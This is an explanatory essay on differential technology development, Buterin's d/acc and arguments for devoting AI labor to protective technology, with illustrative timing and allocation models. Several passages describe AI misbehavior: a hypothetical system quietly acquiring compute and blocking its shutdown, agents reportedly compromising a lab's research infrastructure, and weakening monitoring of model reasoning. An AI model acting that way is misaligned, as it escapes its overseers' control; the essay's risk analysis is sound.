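# Defensive acceleration and the case for spending AI labor on protective technology

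## The idea of developing protective technology first

Defensive acceleration is the argument that a society should speed up the technologies that protect it relative to those that endanger it. Its supporters want to keep the benefits of technical progress while lowering the chance of catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. The academic form of the idea is differential technology development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned it into a political program in 2023 under the name d/acc. Some investors now use the label def/acc for start-ups that build defenses. Some proponents have recently extended the idea, arguing that AI systems should do much of the protective research.

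The idea is much older than the terms for it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to persuade rulers not to attack other states and taught cities under attack how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

### Why the order of inventions matters

The modern name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, a 2002 survey of the ways humanity could destroy itself or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a complete ban is hardest to achieve where the work needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on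 tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment could be fatal to everyone.

Bostrom thought people had more power over how fast different technologies develop and, potentially, over their order. He therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He wanted defenses against self-copying machines in place before many independent powers could get the offensive version, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain. That deadline may come well after the weapon is invented.

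The word "differential" matters because speeding up a weapon and its defense equally doesn't shorten the time society spends unprotected. Suppose a new weapon becomes widely available in year 10 and the defense against it comes into general use in year 14, leaving society unprotected for four years. If both arrive two years earlier, the unprotected period starts sooner but still lasts four years. If only the defense arrives five years earlier, or only the weapon arrives five years later, the defense is in general use before the weapon is widely available.

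Bostrom came back to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in passages that a short introduction to the idea, *Differential technological development*, collects. There he took on the objection that steering research is futile because somebody, somewhere, will build whatever is possible. He called a version of this the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. His answer was that one can grant the conjecture and still care when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, all of which funding can affect. (He also noticed that scientists call it futile to cut research budgets and almost never call it futile to raise them, though the argument cuts both ways.)

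This is why the principle concerns the order in which technologies are developed, not whether they should exist at all. This also distinguishes it from plain enthusiasm for growth. The same introduction quotes Paul Christiano, who imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. He wrote that the nineteenth century would have been much more fun, and that in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

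History supports Bostrom's doubt about bans, though not completely. Sandberg reviewed many attempts to restrain technology and found none that was fully effective. The ones that worked tended to involve large, visible facilities, as with nuclear weapons, or something few people wanted, as with human cloning. Attempts failed more often when the technology needed little infrastructure and demand was strong. In the 1990s, for example, the United States used export controls to try to limit the spread of strong encryption, but they failed because computer code was easy to copy. Sandberg's best example of how the order of inventions can matter is hypothetical. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World could have escaped its great epidemics.

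In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, among the technologies worth having early. He argued that its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway, and that it would shorten the dangerous period before defenses against self-copying machines were ready, whereas those machines would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspected that few people would still class work on superintelligence as protective.

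### Three ways for one technology to make another less dangerous

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) explained to people who fund and regulate research how one technology can lower the risk of another, which Bostrom's definition barely covers. They observed that most work on responsible innovation had tried to shape technologies one at a time. They proposed looking at a whole portfolio of technologies and using their effects on one another. Their model case was climate policy, where low-emission energy reduces the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them.

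Sandbrink and colleagues sort risk-reducing technologies by their relation to the dangerous one. Sandberg, who was one of the co-authors, supplies the examples in his own chapter:

- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a coal or gas plant is a case.
- **Defensive technologies** leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the risk from it. Sandberg offers seat belts and airbags, on the grounds that the basic technology of the car stays the same.
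- **Substitute technologies** deliver a similar benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuel.

The seat belt is a borderline case, because one could equally call it a modification of the car. Examples from biology are clearer. Software that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects dangerous sequences is a safety technology. A vaccine that works against a whole class of viruses is a defensive technology. Some researchers have proposed live-virus vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, and a non-viral way to deliver the same protection would be a substitute for these.

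The scheme works only if someone can foresee, or at least identify, what a technology will do, and someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable".

People have sometimes failed badly to foresee how research would be used. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg still thinks people can predict a technology's dangers when they follow from one of its defining features, as in research that makes viruses more transmissible. He is also more hopeful about prediction when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

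Solar power is an encouraging precedent for speeding up a technology. The price of a solar module fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so early support lowered costs, which raised sales and lowered costs further. Sandberg considers the Manhattan and Apollo projects poor guides because each consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He also argues that a single funder can speed up a protective technology even if most others wrongly pass it over, whereas holding back a dangerous one requires every capable actor to abstain.

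A protective technology may also fail to protect anyone if people don't use it properly. The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks in the 1960s, which Sandberg counts as a safety technology. Resentment in the military delayed the locks' use for years, and according to one account he cites, officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

Sandbrink and colleagues presented their approach as one aid among others, not a substitute for the wider governance of innovation. They thought it could help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. The peer-reviewed version was published in *Science and Public Policy* under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), and keeps the same three categories and two conditions.

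### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin brought the idea to a much larger audience. Fortune (2023) presented his 10,000-word essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets as the way to build it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin agreed with much of this. He pointed to a century of rising life expectancy, a gain so large that the two world wars look small beside it on a chart, and he thought even a decade of delay would be very harmful. He disagreed about the direction of technology, arguing that profit alone would not lead people to develop the technologies that protect them. His examples were the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to restore it, and solar panels, which became cheap because decades of concern about the climate motivated engineers, companies and public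 funders.

The "d" in d/acc stands for several words. *Defense* means building technologies that make it easier to resist an attack than to carry one out. *Differential* means advancing these technologies ahead of those that favor attackers, and discouraging the latter. Buterin told effective altruists, who try to do good through careful reasoning, that d/acc was a rebranding of their idea of differential technology development, with more weight on liberal and democratic values. *Decentralization* is part of that added emphasis and means that protection should not depend on a central authority to decide who is good and who is bad. *Democracy* covers tools that help large groups make decisions, such as pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement between people who otherwise disagree. Buterin admitted that calling such tools "defense" was a stretch.

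He linked defense to freedom because he expected protective technology to work like Switzerland's mountains, which make the country hard to invade and so help it leave a great deal of power with its cantons. Faster vaccines give governments less reason to go after people who spread a disease, and secure computers weaken the case for invading everyone's privacy to catch hackers.

Buterin divided defensive technology into four areas, two in the physical world and two in the world of information:

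- **Large-scale physical defense** includes missile defense, but Buterin put more weight on infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. He expected supply disruption to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- **Biological defense** includes air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection and rapid vaccines. His target was to go from the start of a pandemic to worldwide access to a vaccine or other preventive within a month.
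- **Cyber defense** deals with attacks where reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. His examples include hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a fact about oneself, such as citizenship, without revealing anything else.
- **Information defense** deals with scams, rumors and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who is attacking whom. He praised Community Notes, the system on Twitter that displays a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

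The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. Like its supporters, Buterin thought drug approval was too slow, but he objected to their enthusiasm for military technology. He thought that enthusiasm made sense only if the strongest power could be trusted to stay on the right side of most conflicts indefinitely.

Buterin was at least as wary of the opposite remedy, in which one trusted body controls the most dangerous technology. Some people worried about AI had proposed a single international consortium to build the most advanced systems, and he thought a successful one would gradually become a world government. In nine small social media polls, he asked whether people would rather see one organization monopolize advanced AI for ten years or see everyone wait ten years. The majority chose delay in all nine, by at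 least two to one in seven. Such polls mostly reach people who already follow the person asking, so they are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Buterin also did not believe that competition among many AI developers would keep them in balance without deliberate effort. The most popular piece of Ethereum's network software had fallen from over 70 percent of the system to under 45 percent, but only because people worked to reduce its share. Nielsen (2023) wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay combines ideas that people often take to be in tension.

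A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explained the program by describing what goes wrong when each part is missing. Decentralized acceleration without defense leaves attack easy, so catastrophe remains likely, as does a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. Defense without decentralization fails when the central authority is the source of danger; he cited the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid spreads through the air. People who defend themselves but stop advancing lose the benefits of growth and fall behind anyone who quietly continues.

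The follow-up also answered critics concerned with AI safety, who had told Buterin that building good things faster would not be enough if very powerful AI was only a few years off. He called this the most compelling argument against his essay and proposed two ways to slow dangerous AI development. The first was legal liability for harm from AI, which would extend even to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks and so give them a reason to secure it. The second, for use if liability proved too weak, was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies all signed a new authorization every week. Buterin regarded both as temporary measures that would allow more time to build defenses.

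### Def/acc among founders and funders

The shorter label sometimes just means Buterin's idea, as in the essay *Beyond Defensive Technology*. Investors use it in a narrower, more commercial sense. Matt Clifford's *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024) announced a program for founders of defensive companies at Entrepreneurs First, a firm that backs people before they have a company. Clifford had earlier advised the British government on setting up its AI Safety Institute. He described two responses to a dangerous technology: "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield", by building better defenses. He called the second "close to a free lunch".

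Recruits received a stipend for twelve weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. Entrepreneurs First could then invest $125,000 for 8 percent of a company, and another $125,000 on terms set at a later funding round. Clifford wanted companies working on pandemic detection, on cyber defense for governments and on ways to preserve a shared sense of reality. Microsoft offered the group up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits. Clifford quoted Buterin at length, but his own definition doesn't require defenses to be decentralized, so a company selling a closed product to one government could qualify. Buterin wanted defensive work to be open source wherever possible, and since openness undercuts many business models, he looked for new ways to fund the work as a public good.

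### Misuse, misalignment, structural risk and binding risk

Which defenses are worth building depends on what is likely to go wrong, and with AI the candidates differ in kind.

**Misuse** means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. A small group might use an AI system to help design a deadlier virus, order the DNA from a commercial laboratory and release the virus. Buterin wrote in 2023 that customers could already order a genetic sequence and receive the synthesized material within five days. Sandberg expects AI-supported genetics and laboratory automation to let more people do dangerous work.

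**Misalignment** means AI systems pursuing goals that their developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might train a very capable system to run its supply chain. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the system might quietly acquire computing power and block attempts to switch it off, even though nobody wanted harm.

**Structural risk** is harm from the way AI changes competition, power, work or public knowledge, with no single party at fault. For example, firms might hand more and more decisions to AI because rivals that do so are winning. Each step makes sense for the firm taking it, but eventually people no longer direct the economy. Buterin feared the same process among civilizations, with those that insist on human control losing out to those that give it up.

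A risk can fall into more than one of these categories. Buterin also worried that AI surveillance and robot armies would let a handful of people rule a country without the cooperation of its soldiers and officials. Those rulers would be misusing AI, but there would also be a structural change, because ruling would no longer require human cooperation, even after they were gone.

The **binding risk** is the one that would cause a catastrophe first if nothing more were done about any of the risks. If, without further effort, an engineered pandemic would strike in year 4 and a misaligned AI system would seize control in year 7, misuse is the binding risk. If better vaccines and air filters then delay the pandemic to year 10, misalignment becomes the binding risk, even though the AI system hasn't changed. The binding risk isn't necessarily the most severe one, since the pandemic in year 4 might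 kill far fewer people than the takeover in year 7.

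## The argument for giving this work to AI, premise by premise

Differential technology development began as advice about which research people should do first. In the past few years several writers have given similar advice about AI labor, meaning the research and engineering work that AI systems do. A company's supply of it depends on its computing power and on what its systems can do. The argument for spending a good deal of AI labor on protective technology has five steps:

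1. AI labor will become abundant.
2. By default, nearly all of it will go into products and into making AI more capable.
3. For a while, AI systems will be able to speed up defensive work a great deal without being able to overpower the people who built them.
4. When progress is fast, a small change in timing can put a defense ahead of its threat.
5. So, during that period, whoever controls AI labor should give a substantial share of it to defense.

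Steps 1 and 2 come mainly from the AI policy researcher Julian Hazell, who in 2024 urged AI companies to pledge part of their AI labor to defense. Step 3 comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025). Step 4 is central to *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle very rapid AI progress. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025 and released in early 2026, Ajeya Cotra described what would have to be true for such a plan to work. She was then a senior adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

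These writers have different dangers in mind. Hazell wanted AI labor for alignment research, governance, and defenses in areas such as computer security and biology. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt gave more weight to tools that help people foresee problems and reach agreements, alongside tools against particular risks, such as screening that stops someone from synthesizing a pandemic virus. Cotra's list is similar. Carlsmith's aim is narrower. He wrote that Buterin's d/acc covers every kind of technology and problems as varied as Covid and authoritarianism, whereas his own question was how AI labor could help with the alignment problem. He ranks automated alignment research first, which is a safety technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' scheme, but he also lists hardening the wider world. A reader can therefore accept the argument for one purpose and reject it for another. Step 3, for example,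 might hold for software but not for vaccines.

### How much AI labor there is and where it goes

Hazell called the resource "cognitive assets", meaning the quantity and quality of artificial thinking that a developer can draw on over a given period. For a company that builds language models, the quantity is the number of tokens (the word fragments these models read and write) that its computers can produce, and the quality is how useful those tokens are. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets raise the quantity, and better models raise the quality. A company can also increase its cognitive assets by using tokens to find better training methods, which make its later tokens more useful.

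Figures from OpenAI support the first step, at least inside that company. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organization until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher by usage was using more than $600 of AI a day, and each researcher in the top tenth was using more than $7,000.

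An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, though. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. So agent hours are already plentiful, but a defensive project that uses them still needs people who know the field and can direct the work.

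Cotra expected AI systems to outdo the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. This may happen sooner. In March 2026 she published "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)". The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reported that predictions she had made in January were already starting to come true.

Hazell doubted that enough of the abundant AI labor would go to defense without a special effort. He thought that selling AI services had mostly been good for society, but that developers would be pushed to use their AI labor on training methods, experiments and chips to stay ahead of rivals. Every developer might prefer that all of them spent more on safety, but any one that did so alone could fall behind.

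Cotra described a default path in which almost all AI labor goes into making better AI, more AI and more chips. Much of the rest would speed up the production of things people already want to buy, and society spends little of its income on biodefense today. All the leading companies say they'll use AI to make later AI safe. If that plan fails, she thinks it will most likely be because they never moved much AI labor to safety work. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might put only 100 on it.

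OpenAI has published limited evidence of what happens to freed computing power. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analyzed. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. This is only one week at one company, and some of the work that moved may itself have been safety research. Still, the episode fits step 2, because the computing power went to the next research project in line and nothing about the restriction pushed it toward defense.

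The market will supply some defenses without help. Forethought expects that outside effort may speed up a tool with obvious commercial value by only a few weeks or months. The gain might be many months or even years if nobody has a strong reason to pay for the tool, or if it is hard to picture in advance. Step 2 therefore matters most for defenses without a paying customer. The paper recommends forecasting and negotiation tools, but these may not be the best examples, since executives and politicians have their own reasons to want them.

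### When AI is useful for defense and still controllable

Carlsmith's case for step 3 starts from two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems do the next round of research. In the second, AI systems that are already safe to use make more capable systems safe to use, and those systems then do the next round of safety work. He counts three things as safety work: making AI systems safe, measuring and forecasting how risky they are, and improving the ability of companies and governments to hold back when they need to.

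If only the first loop runs on AI labor, and people do the safety research at human speed, capabilities will probably advance faster than safety unless somebody restrains them. The second loop can prevent this by keeping up with the first or by giving people better ways to slow it down.

Carlsmith calls the best time to run the second loop the "sweet spot". AI systems in the sweet spot are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to do the work, but have no real chance of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The sweet spot therefore depends on those precautions as well as on the systems' abilities. Better computer security, which AI labor could help build, would keep a system of a given ability harmless for longer. There may be several sweet spots, because AI might be able to help negotiators before it can help alignment researchers. Past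 the sweet spot, AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and people would depend on them not wanting to.

Carlsmith isn't sure that a sweet spot will exist. AI may become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or the useful period may be too short to matter. People may also fail to get good safety work out of the systems, in part because they can't tell good work from bad. By his account, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, were more pessimistic in 2024. They held that humanity shouldn't attempt to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter humans who resulted. If they're right, step 3 is false for alignment research. Carlsmith answers that giving up on AI labor now would discard the most powerful tool available before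 anyone has seriously tried to use it. That is a good reason to try, though it doesn't show that the attempt would work.

Cotra applies this step to crunch time, her name for the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research and little time is left to prepare. In such a period, progress that people had expected to take ten years or more might take a year or two, or even six months. Her plan needs a window in which AI can transform safety research and can still be controlled. People must be able to see the window coming, and it must last at least six months or a year even if nobody slows AI progress down. If AI went from a threshold of general ability to vast superintelligence within days or weeks, there would be no time to redirect AI labor.

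Cotra's argument also requires the systems to be good at more than AI research. In one bad scenario, they are very good at making the next model learn from fewer examples but useless for everything else. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that such a narrow system wouldn't be very troubling on its own. Cotra answered that it might find a training method that suddenly produces a powerful general system. People would then have spent the last six months watching the danger approach without any AI labor suited to defense. Wiblin suggested another bad scenario, in which a system specialized in altering viruses arrives before any system that understands medicine and society well enough to devise countermeasures.

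Some bad luck of this kind is likely. Training works best on tasks where success is quick to recognize, such as writing a program that can be run to see if it works. Cotra noticed that AI already helped her friends in machine learning much more than it helped her with research strategy and grant decisions. A company can train a system to write convincing plans for producing protective equipment well before it can train one to manage the thousands of people and robots who carry them out. Carlsmith's diagrams don't show this problem because they put capability on a single scale, but he lists the late arrival of safety-relevant skills among his main practical worries.

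Cotra had two partial answers. Much AI safety research closely resembles ordinary machine learning, so AI that speeds up one should speed up the other. Systems that are good at AI research could also help train successors with the missing skills, such as those needed for biodefense. This is partly why she focuses on crunch time, even though she thinks people should use AI for defense as soon as it helps. Companies also choose which skills to develop. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more, but prioritizes automating AI and alignment research.

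In computer security the window may already be open. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that models were becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and that there was a "narrow window" to use the best of them to secure critical systems. Events at OpenAI, his company, suggest that it could be hard to tell when such a window closes. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it uses for training. That is very far from overpowering humanity, but Pachocki also reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading models' written reasoning, its main method for monitoring them.

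### How a few months can change the outcome

In support of step 4, Forethought argues that when AI is advancing quickly, its capabilities can change greatly within a few months. A modest push might then be enough for a countermeasure to arrive before the dangerous ability instead of after it. Even if the market would have produced the countermeasure two years later, having it during those two years could prevent a catastrophe.

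Suppose, using invented numbers, that a threat arrives in month 18. A defense needs 12 months of research, followed by a deployment lag of 8 months, which is the time between having a working defense and enough people using it to matter. The defense arrives in month 20, two months too late. If AI labor makes the research run 1.5 times as fast, the research takes 8 months and, with the deployment lag unchanged, the defense arrives in month 16.

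Now suppose the 20 months consist of 4 months of research and 16 of deployment. The same speed-up saves little more than a month, and the defense arrives after the threat.

| Illustrative case | Research (months) | Deployment (months) | Defense arrives | Before the threat in month 18? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long research, no speed-up | 12 | 8 | Month 20 | No |
| Long research, 1.5 times as fast | 8 | 8 | Month 16 | Yes |
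| Long deployment, no speed-up | 4 | 16 | Month 20 | No |
| Long deployment, research 1.5 times as fast | 2.7 | 16 | Month 18.7 | No |

The defense is ready in time if *R*/*s* + *D* is less than *T*, where *R* is the number of months research takes at normal speed, *s* is the speedup, *D* is the number of months deployment takes, and *T* is the month the threat arrives. Research has to run more than 1.2 times as fast in the first case and more than twice as fast in the second. If deployment alone takes 18 months or longer, no research speedup is enough. A late start also uses up the time saved. With long research at 1.5 times the normal speed, a project that begins in month 3 finishes in month 19, a month after the threat arrives.

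Extra AI labor doesn't raise *s* in proportion, either. Cotra pointed out that a hard theoretical problem may need three or four insights, each depending on the one before. A hundred AI systems working in parallel might find each insight sooner, but they would still have to find them in order. Physical experiments and diplomacy also limit how fast the work can go. Even if AI drafted an excellent treaty, diplomats would probably still have to meet and agree to it.

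When deployment takes most of the time, it is better to shorten deployment. In the second case, cutting it from 16 months to 13 would put the defense in place in month 17 without speeding up research. Forethought's suggestions for speeding up a useful tool begin with collecting training data, writing tests that measure how well a system does the job, and persuading whoever controls computing power to allocate more of it, but they also include making tools easier to use and preparing institutions to adopt them. Cotra would likewise start now on whatever has a long lead time, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, because AI may not be much help with those when the danger comes.

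Another option is to delay the threat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that prevention can keep up. In the example, if the threat arrives in month 21 instead of month 18, both defenses are ready in time without any speed-up, regardless of how their 20 months are split between research and deployment.

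In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt explain why they would still put more effort into speeding up good tools than into slowing down bad ones. Like Sandberg, they think a single actor can speed up a technology but can't hold one back. They add that few people object to protective tools, whereas slowing a technology down provokes opposition from its supporters.

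For a company with a great deal of AI labor, the choice is less sharp than this suggests, because any labor it moves from AI research to defense slows the research and speeds up the defense. Cotra similarly described a pause as a matter of degree, in which anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of AI labor can go into further AI progress. During a partial pause, the rest would do defensive work. Given a clear warning that superintelligence was a year away, she would want society to stretch that year to ten or twenty, with AI still advancing slowly throughout.

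Some critics think the time available is far too short for the hardest problem, aligning superintelligent AI. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. His group doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align such an AI, even if AI speeds up the safety research, and he called the companies' plans for doing so "nebulous". This objection applies much more to Carlsmith's version of the argument than to the defense of software or public health. Someone planning a vaccine can roughly estimate how many months research and deployment will take, but nobody can do that for alignment, so nobody can say whether research at 1.5 times the normal speed, or ten times, would finish before the threat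 arrives.

### Whether defensive tools bring the threat forward too

Work on the defense may also bring the threat forward, which the example so far leaves out. A system that automates one kind of research may help people automate another, and a successful defensive product may attract more money to AI in general. Suppose the faster defense still arrives in month 16, but the work behind it moves the threat from month 18 to month 15. Society is then unprotected for one month, instead of the two months it would have been without the project. The exposure is shorter, but it comes sooner, when other preparations are less advanced, and a month may be long enough for a catastrophe.

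Forethought's reply depends on the tool. Some tools, such as software that helps parties negotiate, have little to do with core AI research. They may add to the excitement that attracts investors, but they also draw talented people away from work on AI itself, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the net effect on AI progress to be very small. They concede that other tools could speed up AI noticeably. For those, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the benefit of the extra preparation the world could do if AI advanced more slowly. They add that going without such tools will be a greater loss as AI does more of the world's important work.

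This is convincing for negotiation software and probably for systems that watch for new diseases. It is much less convincing for automated alignment research, since a system that can design and run safety experiments can probably do the same for capabilities. The field's history gives this worry some support. Pachocki wrote that progress on alignment had generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers and was also key to making the first AI assistants. For alignment research, Forethought describes how to weigh this drawback but doesn't estimate its size.

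Some people also use the need for defense as a reason to speed up AI. Pachocki called it the strongest argument he could see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warned against letting it become an excuse for recklessness. The five steps don't establish that conclusion, because they concern how to divide existing AI labor. A smarter model gives more labor to everyone who can use it, including attackers and people working on the next model. The case for training faster therefore depends on defenders getting the new model first or getting more out of it than attackers do.

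### From the premises to a share of the labor

Even if the first four steps are true, step 5 needs two more assumptions. The first is that a lack of work that AI can do is holding the defense back. In the case with 16 months of deployment, the defense mostly lacks other things, such as factories or people willing to adopt it. The second is that the protection is worth more than whatever the same labor would have produced elsewhere, which might have been a new medicine. Both assumptions hold for only some defenses. AI labor suits projects in which research takes most of the time and AI systems are already good at that research. Other projects need money, construction and political agreement early.

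Hazell proposed that the companies pledge a "non-trivial fraction" of their AI labor to protection against existential threats. They could write the pledge into their charters or entrust part of the labor to a body that puts safety first. They could also adopt shared principles through an industry group so that no company had to act alone. He admitted that it would be hard to specify in advance what counts as defensive.

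The best-known figure comes from Forethought, where Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that perhaps 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should concentrate on such tools now, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. Those are shares of a small professional field and don't show how a company should divide its computing power.

The premises don't establish what percentage of AI labor to spend on defense either, and the illustrative example shows why a fixed percentage would be a poor rule. If the research takes 12 months at normal speed, doing it slightly more than 1.2 times as fast is enough to finish the defense in time. More labor only adds a margin, which has some value because nobody knows exactly when the threat will arrive. If the research takes 4 months, the defense is still late even with enough labor to do it 1.5 times as fast, and the money for that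 labor might do more good if spent on a factory.

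## Does the argument need misuse or disruption to come before misalignment?

How much AI labor a defense deserves also depends on what the same labor could do for alignment. Only one version of the argument for defensive labor needs a forecast that misuse or structural disruption will strike before misalignment does. A skeptic might say the whole case rests on that forecast, since vaccines and air filters are wasted effort if a misaligned AI system seizes control before anyone releases an engineered virus. In the other versions, though, the order of the dangers matters mainly for deciding when to do the work.

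### What each version assumes about the order

The boldest version of the argument holds that misuse will come before misalignment, so defense should come first too. *Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong from the time of GPT-3, makes this case against the priorities of a grant-maker, the Future Fund. The fund had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 15 percent if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is built, meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual work at least as well as people. The essay argues that AI improves in steps and that each step soon spreads from one research group to everybody else, so some people will use an almost superhuman system to do harm before there is a fully superhuman one that could do harm through misalignment. For example, the developers of the image generator DALL-E had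 blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, and those were among the first things people made with its freely available successor, Stable Diffusion.

The author concluded that the fund's 15 percent applies only if humanity first survives deliberate harm, and that the unconditional risk from misalignment is "well below 5%". This implies a better than two-in-three chance that humanity never faces the misalignment danger in its original form. The author described several ways this could happen, including a misuse catastrophe, a solution to misuse that also solves alignment, and restrictions on AI research like those that slowed work on nuclear and biological weapons, but gave no separate probability for any of them.

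A commenter objected that misuse could make the alignment problem irrelevant only if the misuse was itself an existential catastrophe, and doubted that AI short of superintelligence could cause one. The author then gave the example of someone ordering every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. The commenter thought this would become dangerous only very shortly before ordinary misalignment did, so preventing it would gain little time. That is a good reply to the claim that misuse will destroy humanity much earlier than misalignment would. It is a weaker argument against defensive technology in general, because a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be well worth preventing even if it had no effect on the alignment problem.

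The order has some independent support. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* says that many of the most dangerous capabilities may arrive before AI transforms the whole economy. Software abilities, such as help with hacking or designing a biological weapon, face fewer practical barriers than anything that requires new hardware.

Under the portfolio version, AI labor should go toward addressing both dangers because nobody knows which will come first. Hazell's proposed pledge fits this version, since it covered both alignment research and defenses. So does an observation in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments. The report says that efforts to manage the risks of AI will probably fail to prevent some incidents, which makes society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them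 important.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify dividing the labor, though. If every hour of work removed as much risk as the hour before, putting all the labor on the larger risk would often be best. The portfolio version depends on diminishing returns, meaning that the first hours on a neglected problem achieve more than later hours on a crowded one.

Another version of the argument relies on the same defenses working against several kinds of attacker. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* briefly argues that if AI improves slowly enough, society will have time to invest in defensive technology, AI for cyberdefense, and AI that oversees other AI, all of which make it harder for powerful AI agents to disempower humanity. This version doesn't need misuse or disruption to come before misalignment, but it does need the defenses to hold against a misaligned AI, which is far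 from certain. It also favors defenses that work against both human and AI attackers. Better computer security would obstruct both criminals and rogue AIs, whereas a tool for spotting forged videos of politicians would do little to stop an AI from copying itself onto other machines.

Structural disruption complicates this question because it can cause misalignment as well as precede it. *Alignment is not all you need* points out that the pressure to be first might keep companies from properly implementing an alignment solution, even if they had one. Work that eased this pressure, such as building tools that help rivals reach agreements, would then protect against both disruption and misalignment.

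### A model of how to divide the labor

A small model shows why the order can drop out. It is an invention for the sake of illustration, and its numbers come from no published estimate. Suppose a developer gives a share *d* of its AI labor to defense and the rest to alignment. The chance of a catastrophe from misuse is *m*, and the chance of one from misalignment is *a*:

*m* = 0.10 × e^(−2*d*)

*a* = 0.20 × e^(−2(1 − *d*))

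Survival = (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)

Without any labor, the risks would be 10 percent and 20 percent. The exponentials represent diminishing returns. Each additional tenth of the labor supply removes about 18 percent of the remaining risk, and spending the entire supply on one risk would cut it by 86 percent. The model multiplies the chances of avoiding each catastrophe because humanity has to avoid both to survive.

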